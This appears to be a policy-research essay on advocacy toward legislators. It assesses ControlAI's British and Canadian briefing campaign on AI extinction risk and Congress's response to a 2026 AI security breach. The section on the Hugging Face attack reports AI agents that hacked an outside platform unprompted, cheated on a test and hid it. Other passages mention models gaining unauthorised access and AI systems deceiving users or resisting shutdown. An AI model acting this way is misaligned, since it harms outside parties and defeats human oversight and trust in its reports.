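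Information about voters has a better record of changing votes than information about the problem, but none of these trials compared the two directly in one legislature. Results also varied for each kind of information. Polls changed votes in New Mexico, but they didn't change the beliefs of the few legislators who opened Kalla and Porter's summary. Facts about policy influenced Brazilian mayors and the legislators who met the caucus employee, but not those who met the veteran. The best evidence is about the messenger, because the employee and the veteran gave the same facts to members of the same legislature. Constituents may know less about a bill than nonpartisan staff do, but they can vote against a legislator who ignores them.

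Researchers know much less about how long these effects last, and a movement gains an ally only if they do last. The trials in New Hampshire, Michigan and New Mexico recorded votes on particular proposals, not what the same legislators did a year later. A legislator who voted for the bullying bill after a few calls may have come to care about bullying or may have soon forgotten about it.

Hardly any of these experiments measured activation either. Cosponsoring a bill comes closest, but it may take only a signature. Camp and colleagues' results therefore don't refute Hall and Deardorff, who expect lobbyists to get little from hostile or uncommitted legislators. A researcher could test the subsidy theory by offering a skilled assistant to a random half of the tenants' existing allies and comparing how much work each group did on lead over a session.

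### A new issue with no party line

The trials suggest that a new issue is a good one on which to seek votes, because most legislators will have weak preferences, as in Michigan, and no party leader will be telling them how to vote. If the tenants can get constituents to call all 200 legislators just before the vote, even an effect of 4 percentage points, a third of Bergan and Cole's estimate, would gain about eight votes. That would raise 95 supporters to 103 and pass the bill, but a bill with only 60 supporters would still fail.

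But a new issue may not have a bill at all. Advocates then have to ask legislators for something optional, such as a public statement or a new proposal, instead of a vote. The research sheets did badly at getting optional acts. Personal briefings should do better, particularly if nonpartisan experts or constituents give them. But the veteran's experience is a warning to any advocacy group that relies on its own staff, including ControlAI, which briefs legislators on the risk of human extinction from AI. Advocates should also expect more from legislators with a related interest than from legislators chosen at random. Hall and Deardorff note that a newcomer to Congress may be an environmentalist at heart but do little about it because she has no relevant committee seat. Environmental groups could get her to act without first having to change her mind.

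Polls are riskier on a new issue. Legislators probably have little idea what their constituents think, so a good survey could influence them a lot. But voters may not have thought much about the issue either, and their answers could change if the question is worded differently or opponents start to advertise. A movement that wins legislators' votes with a poll showing 70 per cent support may lose them if a later poll shows 45 per cent.

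The greatest danger is that the parties will eventually take sides. Karol distinguishes between parties that respond to a group already in their coalition, parties that bring in a new group and parties that experiment on "groupless" issues, where no organised group has a strong stake. These types differ in how quickly the party changes, how long its new position lasts and how much of the change comes from incumbents. A politician who takes up a groupless issue can drop it without being punished. If landlords later become important donors to one party, its members may abandon lead testing even if the tenants briefed them carefully. Those the tenants persuaded are more likely to keep supporting it if the tenants have by then become a group that the party needs.

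## Briefing legislators on extinction risk from AI

In late 2024 the non-profit ControlAI began asking British politicians to take a position on the risk of human extinction from AI, which few of them had said anything about. ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, by which it means AI more powerful than any person, company or nation. Its campaign is the best-documented attempt to persuade legislators of this risk, but most of the documents come from ControlAI or people who work with it.

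lgonza co-wrote the fullest assessment in 2026. Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also had a chance to comment on their draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism. They also recommend that donors give ControlAI more money, so their figures need careful checking.

### From a cold email to Parliament

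ControlAI's staff write to legislators they have never met and brief those who agree to a meeting. They ask each one to sign a public statement, encourage signatories to speak about the issue, and then help them act in Parliament.

In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes the meetings, most of which she led with a colleague. Legislators were often surprised to learn that when AI systems deceive their users or resist being shut down, no engineer has programmed them to. One legislator stopped her halfway through to ask what a single politician could do about the threat, so she now suggests practical steps earlier. She also advises accepting coffee if a legislator offers it, because visitors who make their points and hurry off look like salespeople.

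The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI but warns that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it says the UK can gain the benefits and reduce the risks by keeping its promise to introduce binding rules for the most powerful systems.

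Some signatories have gone further. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath argued for an international pause. The House of Lords, Parliament's unelected upper chamber, held two debates on superintelligence in January 2026. The Labour MP Alex Sobel has proposed an amendment on emergency shutdown powers and a bill to ban superintelligence. lgonza counts 20 public statements on extinction risk that came from the briefings, or about one for every six signatories.

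### How many have signed

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI, which had about three full-time advisers working on the UK, had held more than 160 meetings. lgonza puts the signatories at 8.9 per cent of all parliamentarians, which looks too high. The UK's legislatures have more than 1,600 members in total, so 125 is less than 8 per cent.

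ControlAI has since used the same approach abroad. By August 2026 it had briefed more than 400 legislators in the UK, Canada, the United States and Germany, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. With about one full-time adviser in the United States, it met 18 members of Congress and staff from more than 90 congressional offices in roughly nine months.

Canada is the most encouraging case. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 Canadian MPs and senators in just over nine months, in work led by the AI researcher Samuel Buteau. More than 30 Canadian legislators have signed a statement, stronger than the British one, that calls on Canada to negotiate an international ban on superintelligence. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois's MPs, so the signature count may understate the support. ControlAI's staff have also given evidence to Canadian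 parliamentary committees.

The results in Germany are less encouraging so far. ControlAI also has one staff member there, but in April 2026 its German statement listed only one supporter, Matthias David Mieves.

### Whether support grew faster over time

García Martínez describes three phases in the growth of support in the UK. The first supporter was the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to go first. The number of supporters then rose steadily from about ten to between 40 and 50 as the team kept giving briefings. After that, she says, each new supporter took less effort. Existing supporters introduced their colleagues, more constituents wrote to their MPs, and politicians found it easier to sign once people they trusted had done so. She wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster".

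The published totals don't show supporters signing up faster after the first hundred. ControlAI began its briefings in the autumn of 2024 and passed 100 supporters in December 2025, an average of seven or eight a month. It then gained about 25 in the five months to May 2026, or five a month. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI's website gave the same figure in August.

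Growth may have sped up earlier, between the fortieth supporter and the hundredth, as García Martínez says. It may have slowed later because the most willing politicians had already signed, and because ControlAI had begun to talk to its supporters about a ban instead of just collecting names for the original statement. In September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to back Sobel's bill, as Stan reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. So the campaign had not stalled, but the number of signatures had not snowballed either.

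### What the conversion rate measures

ControlAI says that about half of the UK legislators it briefs go on to support the campaign. lgonza gives the exact figure as 48.5 per cent and says it covers only politicians who did not already support the campaign when the meeting began. It excludes anyone who signed by email without a meeting or in person before the briefing started. This is sensible, because the briefings did not produce those signatures.

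The rule also implies that many politicians signed without a briefing. If the 160 meetings were with 160 different politicians, a rate of 48.5 per cent gives about 78 signatures, which leaves about 47 of the 125 signatories who signed some other way. That number would be higher if some meetings were repeat visits. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents produced only five to ten signatories, even though ControlAI's British subscribers sent more than 10,000. Most of the 47 must therefore have signed because a colleague or ControlAI asked them to.

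"Conversion" here is a sales term for the share of meetings that end in a signature. It doesn't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. ControlAI wrote to every legislator but could brief only those who agreed to meet, and people who already worry about AI are more likely to accept a meeting.

Suppose an organisation writes to 1,000 politicians, of whom 100 already worry about AI and would sign if anyone asked. Seventy of these accept a meeting, as do 90 of the other 900. If all 70 worried politicians sign and eight of the others do, 78 of the 160 people briefed have signed, or just under 49 per cent, but the organisation has persuaded eight people. It would have persuaded all 78 if none of the 160 had held any view beforehand.

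ControlAI probably falls between these extremes. Its staff say they often meet legislators who have never heard of superintelligence but leave as supporters. But the signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and Lord Clement-Jones, who chaired a House of Lords committee on AI in 2017–18. García Martínez found that a legislator's party affected the meetings less than personal background, such as training in computer science, an interest in environmental problems or a child who works in technology, as Hall and Deardorff's theory of lobbying would predict. At least some of the briefings activated people with a related interest instead of converting sceptics.

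Party does seem to affect who signs, however. Of the 44 MPs on ControlAI's published list, 15 were elected in 2024 for the Greens, Plaid Cymru, the Scottish National Party and two small Northern Irish parties, which together won only 20 seats. Another 25 were elected for Labour, which won 411 seats, and three for the Conservatives, who won 121. The campaign is cross-party, as ControlAI says, but it has done far better with small parties that have no prospect of running the British government. Their MPs may have recruited each other, or they may have less to lose by criticising the government's AI policy.

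### How much a signature costs

Before the campaign began, several MPs and parliamentary staff told García Martínez that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". They were wrong. The clearest achievement of ControlAI's campaign was showing that advocates could raise extinction with politicians and still be taken seriously. Other advocates had avoided the subject for fear of seeming absurd.

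It is harder to say how much each politician risked. lgonza rates the request as "high" in commitment because it concerns a controversial and technical subject. But signatories only had to repeat that eminent people have called the risk of extinction from AI a priority, not say in their own words that AI could cause extinction. The statement doesn't mention a ban, a particular bill or any public spending. A Labour MP who signed was asking a Labour government to keep its own promise. The warning about national security is bolder, but signing was probably a small risk for most politicians, especially once dozens of others had signed.

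Critics made a similar point in comments on *The Spectre Haunting the AI Safety Community*, an essay that presented the campaign as proof that speaking plainly about extinction works. One commenter counted only 35 MPs among the 112 signatories at the time and looked up what five of those MPs, picked at random, had said about AI. Ben Lake of Plaid Cymru had given a speech on the dangers of superintelligence. The other four had either said nothing about AI or talked about deepfakes, sexualised images or the effect of data centres on the climate. The commenter also noted that 33 MPs had signed an early day motion (a formal statement that Parliament rarely debates) calling for limits on AI chatbots. Getting about 35 MPs to sign something critical of AI may therefore not be very difficult.

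Five MPs is a tiny sample, and a politician can care about an issue without leaving much trace online. The essay's defender replied that its purpose was to refute experts who had said politicians would not listen, not to measure ControlAI's impact. That is a fair defence of the narrower claim. But the essay also criticised more cautious organisations, and the number of signatures can't show that they achieved less.

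Another commenter distinguished "fake" political actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies making a lot of money. On this view, politicians will sign a statement once someone raises the issue, but will pass the law only if they believe the argument behind it. The word "fake" is too harsh, because a signature gives advocates something to remind a politician of later. ControlAI's strategy depends on such reminders, since it plans to ask for slightly more each time.

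Even committed allies may have different goals from the people who recruited them. According to Ahmed, Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, leads the campaign in Parliament. She told him that success would mean formally recognising superintelligence as a security threat, with safeguards, but also investing seriously in Britain's own AI industry. ControlAI could accept both, since it objects only to superintelligence, but a government could fund the industry and delay the safeguards.

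### Comparison with other British campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Two are hard to compare because they recruited different people: Greenpeace collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The table shows the others. Its last column divides the number of signatories by the length of the campaign and by lgonza's estimates of how many staff worked on Parliament.

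| Campaign | Politicians recruited | Period | Parliamentary staff | Recruited per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group, against climate targets | About 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
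| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK, on international development | Over 375 | 40 years | 6–8 | 1–2 |

The staffing estimates are too rough to support the assessment's conclusion that ControlAI recruited more politicians per staff member than Zero Hour, because Zero Hour's range includes ControlAI's figure. The two oldest organisations score low partly because the calculation spreads their supporters over decades when the organisations were mostly doing other work.

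The result also depends on which legislators are counted. ControlAI's total includes members of the devolved legislatures, while the People's Pledge total includes only MPs. ControlAI had recruited about 46 MPs by May 2026, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour also averaged 35 MPs a year, and the People's Pledge recruited 87 in its only year. ControlAI's rate falls further if it is measured from September 2024, when García Martínez says the briefings began, instead of from the end of that year.

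lgonza's better argument is that ControlAI had a harder task. The People's Pledge had a former member of Labour's national executive as its director, Boris Johnson's signature within ten days and a poll showing 61 per cent support for a referendum. Zero Hour began after Parliament had already passed a climate law and declared a climate emergency. ControlAI had no contacts in Parliament and an unfamiliar issue. It did have two advantages that the comparison leaves out, a government promise to regulate and a public warning from famous scientists, but matching Zero Hour's pace from that start is still impressive. The comparison is also a demanding one, because all eight campaigns are well known and fairly successful.

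### Backbenchers and ministers

Most of the politicians ControlAI has briefed are backbenchers, legislators who do not hold government office. AI companies have far better access to ministers. lgonza and a co-author searched the government's published records of ministers' meetings from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI with the industry or its supporters, and roughly one with ControlAI.

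Ministers at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 meetings with the industry, about five a week, and none with ControlAI. Industry voices outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind had 37 meetings with them, more than all the non-industry groups combined.

These figures show that ControlAI was winning over people with little direct control of AI policy while the industry talked to those who had it. ControlAI has also briefed the prime minister's office, however, which may matter more than many backbench meetings. The figures don't show that companies changed policy. Ministers meet companies for many reasons, including investment and jobs, and the assessment acknowledges that these meetings are part of their work. We also can't compare the two sides' access to backbenchers, because MPs don't have to publish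 their meetings.

Officials can learn about the risk from other sources. In November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that AI might soon advance faster than people's ability to control it. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he cited the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. ControlAI may have made MPs more receptive to this warning, but the institute would have studied the risk without ControlAI. In the trial with the disabled veteran, a nonpartisan source also did better than an advocate.

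lgonza admits that some signatories might have reached the same views without ControlAI. The assessment still considers ControlAI the main cause, because so many legislators had acknowledged the extinction risk only in the UK. That is weak evidence by itself, since the UK government had taken an unusual interest in AI risk before the campaign began. The signatures in Canada are better evidence, because they followed soon after ControlAI started work there. The AI security incidents of summer 2026 can't explain the British total either, because 125 politicians had signed before they happened.

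### Randomising the briefings

ControlAI could measure its effect fairly cheaply by briefing legislators in random order. It wants to brief all of them eventually but doesn't have the staff to do so at once, so some will have to wait anyway. It could then compare the legislators it has briefed with those still waiting.

The best place to start would be a new country, where few legislators have heard from the campaign. ControlAI plans to work in every G7 country, so it will have several chances to do this. Researchers would first record what each legislator had already said about AI. They would then pair legislators of similar party, seniority and interest in technology, and toss a coin to decide which of each pair is invited to a briefing now and which waits nine months. Every legislator should receive the statement by email with a request to sign it, so that the comparison measures the effect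 of offering a briefing rather than the effect of asking for a signature.

Suppose the trial includes 400 legislators. ControlAI invites 200 to a briefing, and 60 accept. Thirty of those 60 sign, as do five of the 140 who declined, for a total of 35 signatures. Among the 200 still waiting, 20 sign in response to the email alone. The invitations therefore gained 15 extra signatures, or one for every four briefings, although ControlAI could truthfully report that half of the legislators it briefed signed. Researchers must compare everyone invited with everyone waiting, because legislators who accept a meeting may already be more inclined to sign.

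If García Martínez is right that support spreads between colleagues, some legislators still waiting for a briefing will sign because a briefed colleague persuaded them, and the trial will understate the effect of the briefings. Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole groups, such as all the members from one region, to be briefed or to wait together, but they would then need more legislators to detect the same effect.

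The trial should measure more than signatures. After a year, and before anyone on the waiting list was briefed, researchers who did not know which group each legislator was in could review speeches, parliamentary questions and votes. ControlAI would have to wait longer than nine months to brief the waiting list, which it may be unwilling to do if it thinks superintelligence could arrive before 2030. If the extra speeches came mostly from legislators who had already shown an interest in AI, the briefings would have activated existing sympathisers. If they came from legislators with no such record, ControlAI would have good evidence that it can convert legislators.

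## Whether shocking events create champions

An alarming act by an AI system may get every legislator's attention on the same day, but ControlAI can't choose when that happens, as it can choose which legislators to brief and when. Research on disasters suggests that such events mostly help people who already have a proposal and a sponsor for it. The US Congress's response to an AI security breach in July 2026 fits that pattern, with a few possible exceptions.

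### How an event opens a policy window

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why the American government takes up some issues and ignores others. He drew on his 247 interviews about health and transport policy from the late 1970s. He concluded that policymaking has three "streams" that develop largely independently: problems that officials think they should do something about, proposals that specialists refine for years, and politics, which includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

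An issue is most likely to reach a decision when somebody connects all three. Kingdon called the short periods when this can happen "policy windows" and the people who make the connection "policy entrepreneurs". An entrepreneur may be a legislator, an official or a lobbyist, and often has a favourite solution long before a suitable problem appears.

Suppose thirty children at a school in the tenants' state fall ill from lead in the tap water. If the tenants already have a draft bill and a legislator willing to sponsor it, she can introduce it that week. If they only start drafting after the news breaks, they may need four months, and by then a budget crisis may have replaced lead in the news. The tenants may also lose their chance because the governor orders a round of tests and legislators feel they have dealt with the matter.

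Kingdon thought an event was rarely enough by itself. It usually had to strengthen a worry people already had, or combine with similar events to look like a pattern. An event could also be an early warning, but people would then look for other evidence that the problem was widespread.

Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, studied these events more closely in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as sudden, fairly rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. The harm falls mainly on one place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at about the same time. This last condition matters because the companies and officials who normally dominate an issue have no time to prepare their own account.

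Birkland's definition largely avoids the tautology charge because it refers to features of the event, not its effects. He calls events that meet the definition "potential" focusing events. An oil spill that Congress ignores therefore still counts, as a potential focusing event that failed to focus attention.

### Disasters with and without advocates

Birkland compared how Congress responded to several kinds of disaster. An organised community of seismologists and engineers wanted more earthquake research and safer buildings. In 1977 they helped win a national programme to reduce earthquake hazards, and later earthquakes gave them new chances to argue for improving it. Hurricanes struck more often and did a great deal of damage, but no comparable group of advocates had formed around them. After a hurricane, Congress talked mostly about relief for the victims and much less about reducing future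 damage.

This is useful evidence that advocates affect what officials learn from a disaster. But earthquakes and hurricanes differ in other ways. Forecasters can see a hurricane coming, while the uncertainty about earthquakes may itself attract scientists and research money. The earthquake specialists were also professionals with access to government and hardly any opposition, rather than a movement as Amenta and his colleagues define one.

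The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill strengthened a campaign that was already well under way, in a dispute where both sides were organised. Environmental groups had members, expertise and allies in Congress, but Congress had argued for about fifteen years over who should pay for oil spills, partly because legislators disagreed about whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. In March 1989 the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska, and pictures of dying seabirds made further delay hard to defend. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the following year and left the states free to set stricter rules.

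The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant was harder to interpret because it caused little visible harm. Opponents of nuclear power said it showed how close the country had come to catastrophe, while supporters could say the plant had contained most of the danger. Even terrible, visible harm doesn't guarantee a law. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a Senate proposal to expand background checks for gun buyers got 54 of the 60 votes it needed.

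Neither Kingdon nor Birkland set out to measure whether events turn individual legislators into champions. An issue can rise on the agenda because new people take it up or because its existing champions finally get attention. To tell which happened, a researcher has to check what each person had done on the issue before the event.

### Using, framing and staging an event

A movement uses an event by acting on the attention it creates. After the children fall ill, the tenants can hand legislators a bill, find experts to testify and ask members to call their representatives. A movement that has prepared can do most of this itself, but it still needs at least one legislator willing to introduce the bill.

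Framing means persuading people to accept one account of what happened and who is responsible. The tenants may blame landlords who won't replace old pipes, while landlords blame the water company. Each account suggests a different law. A movement has less control over framing because opponents, journalists and investigators also offer accounts, and the facts may not support its own.

A movement can stage a shocking event itself. The organisers of the Birmingham campaign in 1963 chose a city where they expected Bull Connor's police to react violently. Connor turned dogs and fire hoses on marchers, many of them children, and President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill the next month. The organisers could choose the place and time, but they depended on Connor to react as they expected. A movement that injured people itself would probably lose more support than it gained.

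AI safety advocates are in a similar position to the tenants. They can prepare bills and expert witnesses, and researchers can demonstrate dangerous behaviour in a laboratory, but they can't ethically arrange a real attack.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. No human told them to. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports later testimony by Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents in a cybersecurity test. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Painter said the agents had found ways to cheat on the test and then spent days trying to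 hide it. Anthropic later disclosed three cases in which its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations.

The breach meets most of Birkland's conditions. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested that worse could follow. But the damage was limited, and few voters could picture it as easily as an oil-covered bird. OpenAI also took about a week to discover what its agents had done, so the public and most officials learned of the attack only after it was over.

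### What members of Congress did

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 23 July | Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduce the AI Kill Switch Act. |
| 3 September | Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announce the Stop Rogue AI Act. |
| 10 September | Reports appear that a Senate bill by Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune is gaining momentum after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. |
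| 15 September | Representative Don Beyer and nine colleagues write to House leaders asking for immediate legislation. |
| 30 September | Senator Josh Hawley holds a hearing on "rogue AI". |

Lieu and Moran acted two days after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes their bill, which would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, and a company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

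The bill might not have covered the attack that drew attention to it. It applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack began in an internal test of an unreleased model. In line with Kingdon's theory, the sponsors probably attached a solution they already favoured to a new problem. But they may also have written the bill in a hurry, before the details of the attack were clear.

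Gottheimer and Lawler's first bill was milder. According to *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026), the bill would give a federal standards agency a year to publish security standards for AI agents. Most organisations could ignore them, though federal contractors would face pressure to comply. Cybersecurity companies and AI safety advocates, including the Alliance for Secure AI, supported the bill.

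FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* lists the ten members who signed Beyer's letter, seven Democrats and three Republicans. They called the recent incidents "warning shots" and said dozens of bipartisan AI bills already existed. They wanted House leaders to advance those bills and did not propose a new one.

Hawley's hearing shows how an organised community can explain an event, as the earthquake scientists did. Of the five witnesses Liu describes, three came from organisations that study AI risk: Painter, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The day before the hearing, the advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had sued OpenAI over the attack. OpenAI says the lawsuit has no merit.

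The advocates' evidence helped persuade several senators that there was a problem, but the senators disagreed about how to respond. Hawley treated the agents as a faulty product whose maker should pay for the damage, while Gary Peters and Joni Ernst worried that slowing American companies would help China. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that the hearing closed without agreement on what to do next.

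### Who was already active

The bills, the letter, the hearing and the Senate talks involved 17 leading participants. The table sorts them by their public record before July 2026.

| Officials | Earlier record on AI | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Lieu, Jay Obernolte | Led a House AI task force in 2024 and introduced a broad AI bill together in April 2026 | Already active |
| Don Beyer, Valerie Foushee, Scott Franklin, Sara Jacobs | Served on that task force | Already active |
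| Lori Trahan | Published a draft AI bill with Obernolte in June 2026 | Already active |
| Josh Gottheimer | Was a founding co-chair of House Democrats' AI commission | Already active |
| Josh Hawley | Introduced two AI bills in 2025 | Already active |
| Amy Klobuchar, John Thune | Introduced an AI bill together in 2023 | Already active |
| Ted Cruz | Favoured light regulation and a halt to state AI laws in 2025 | Possible convert |
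| Nathaniel Moran, Mike Lawler | Were not leading figures on AI safety | Possible new champions |
| Gabe Amo, Veronica Escobar, Brian Fitzpatrick | Were not leading figures on AI safety | New signatories |

Eleven of the 17 had already worked on AI, and several had written bills about its dangers or about companies' responsibility for them. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) describes Hawley's proposal to let people sue when AI systems harm them, much the same remedy he promoted at the hearing a year later. GZERO Media's *Senators push bipartisan AI bill for increased transparency, accountability* (2023) reports on Thune and Klobuchar's plan for basic safeguards. The breach gave these people a larger audience and a vivid example.

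Moran is the strongest candidate for a new champion. He introduced the kill switch bill with Lieu, spoke out again in September and became co-chair of a new AI safety caucus in November. Those four months of work took much more commitment than a signature. But he was ready to sponsor a bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, so he had probably been interested beforehand. If so, the breach either prompted him to act on that interest or came at a convenient moment.

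Lawler's commitment also grew. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the American AI Security Act, which he and Gottheimer introduced on 10 November. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before releasing them. Gottheimer had announced this plan on 18 September, about two weeks after the pair proposed mostly voluntary standards. The two bills deal with different parts of the problem, so the second doesn't prove that either man changed his mind. Still, events may have led Gottheimer, already an ally, to ask for more.

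Amo, Escobar and Fitzpatrick may have supported other AI bills without playing a prominent role. Even if they were new to the issue, signing a letter does not make them champions.

Cruz is harder to classify. In 2025 he supported the Trump administration's plan to remove "onerous regulation", according to Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025), and remained interested in stopping states from regulating AI. A year later he was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that part of the bill would block some state laws. Cruz may have changed his views, or he may have accepted federal safety rules to get the limits on state regulation he already wanted.

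### A trend that began before July

Congress was becoming more interested in AI before the breach. In early June, PYMNTS's *Democrats Roll Out Wave of AI Bills as Voter Concerns Mount* (2026) attributed a series of new bills to voters' worries about jobs, their communities and national security. Trahan and Obernolte's June draft became the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits and reports of dangerous incidents. Some of the bills that followed the breach would therefore have appeared without it.

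A fair estimate has to allow for a trend like this. Suppose 10, 12 and 14 legislators sponsor lead bills in the three months before the children fall ill, and 20 do so in the month after. The total rises by six, but two of those were expected from the earlier trend, so the event may have added four sponsors. If three of the four had already campaigned about lead, the event produced one new champion at most. Nobody has published a count of this kind for AI.

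Elections and briefings also overlap with the breach. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) announced the new House caucus on 19 November and cited the summer's incidents as a reason. The caucus began with three co-chairs and 26 other members. Smalley's *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (2026) found it notable that seven of the 26 were Republicans, given the White House's opposition to regulation.

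At least eight of the 29 had served on the 2024 task force, including Beyer. Others, such as Gottheimer and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, had benefited from Public First's advertising during the election campaign. Maloy may have joined because of the breach, her own views, her constituents or the group that helped her. A list of members can't show which, and joining a caucus commits a legislator to very little.

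### Coxon's resignation

In the second week of September, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. He had spent three years at the two companies working on the early stages of training AI models. He said people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that his post got more than 100 million views within days. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at Anthropic, then said publicly that Coxon was right.

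Coxon's resignation was sudden, and it came from someone with inside knowledge and no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate. It still falls outside Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event, because it harmed nobody and told the public about a danger others had already described. It is closer to staging an event than to using one, although a movement can't decide whether or when an insider resigns. Advocates can offer people like Coxon legal help or publicity.

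The Anthropic researchers' warnings drew a broader response than earlier warnings from AI company staff, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Senator Patty Murray, a senior Democrat who rarely joined these debates, called for new rules. So did Senator Mark Kelly, who had published his own AI plan in 2025. Luna and Murray are better evidence of new interest than most of the bill sponsors, but neither had yet done enough to count as a champion.

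Some reports gave Coxon much more credit. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites Semafor's report that, according to people who knew about the Senate talks, his resignation largely motivated the bill. His resignation can't have been the bill's origin, because Thune was already well into writing it in July, more than a month before Coxon resigned, according to The Korea Times, and Thune's earlier bill with Klobuchar dates from 2023. Coxon could still have sped up the negotiations. The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings* more cautiously says that his accusations put pressure on the two senators.

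Coxon's influence is also hard to separate from that of other events. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules in the same week, and the AI companies had disclosed several other incidents during the summer. His warning would probably have got less attention without the attack on Hugging Face, and the attack seemed more serious once an insider had spoken. Kingdon thought events usually needed this kind of combination.

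### Resistance from Trump and Johnson

Momentum in the Senate was brief. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators might introduce their bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stopped by 29 September. Cruz said that the lack of agreement frustrated him and that his committee could not consider a bill until after the election.

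President Trump had meanwhile dismissed the fear that AI would take over the world as a "hoax". He also said the government already had enough power over technology companies, which suggested that he would not sign a bill setting new rules. Common Dreams quotes his claim that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Four years earlier, after another school shooting, Congress had passed its first big gun safety law in decades, but President Biden had wanted it.

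House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN that Congress was "less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Johnson did not plan to act before a six-week recess. He then cancelled a day of votes, so the House left early, a day after Beyer's group released its letter. As Speaker, he could keep the members' bills off the floor without having to win an argument about them.

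Even after the Democrats' gains in November, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate if every Democrat agreed. The new caucus has eight Republicans, counting Moran, and some of them may not vote against Trump. Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligence, hopes Trump will change his mind. He told McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, that the president "changes his mind every day".

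### Where the bills stood in early December

By early December Congress had passed none of the bills meant to prevent another attack like the one on Hugging Face. The kill switch bill was still in committee, and Lieu hoped to pass it before the end of the year. His party had elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House, so he would have more influence in January whether or not the bill passed by then.

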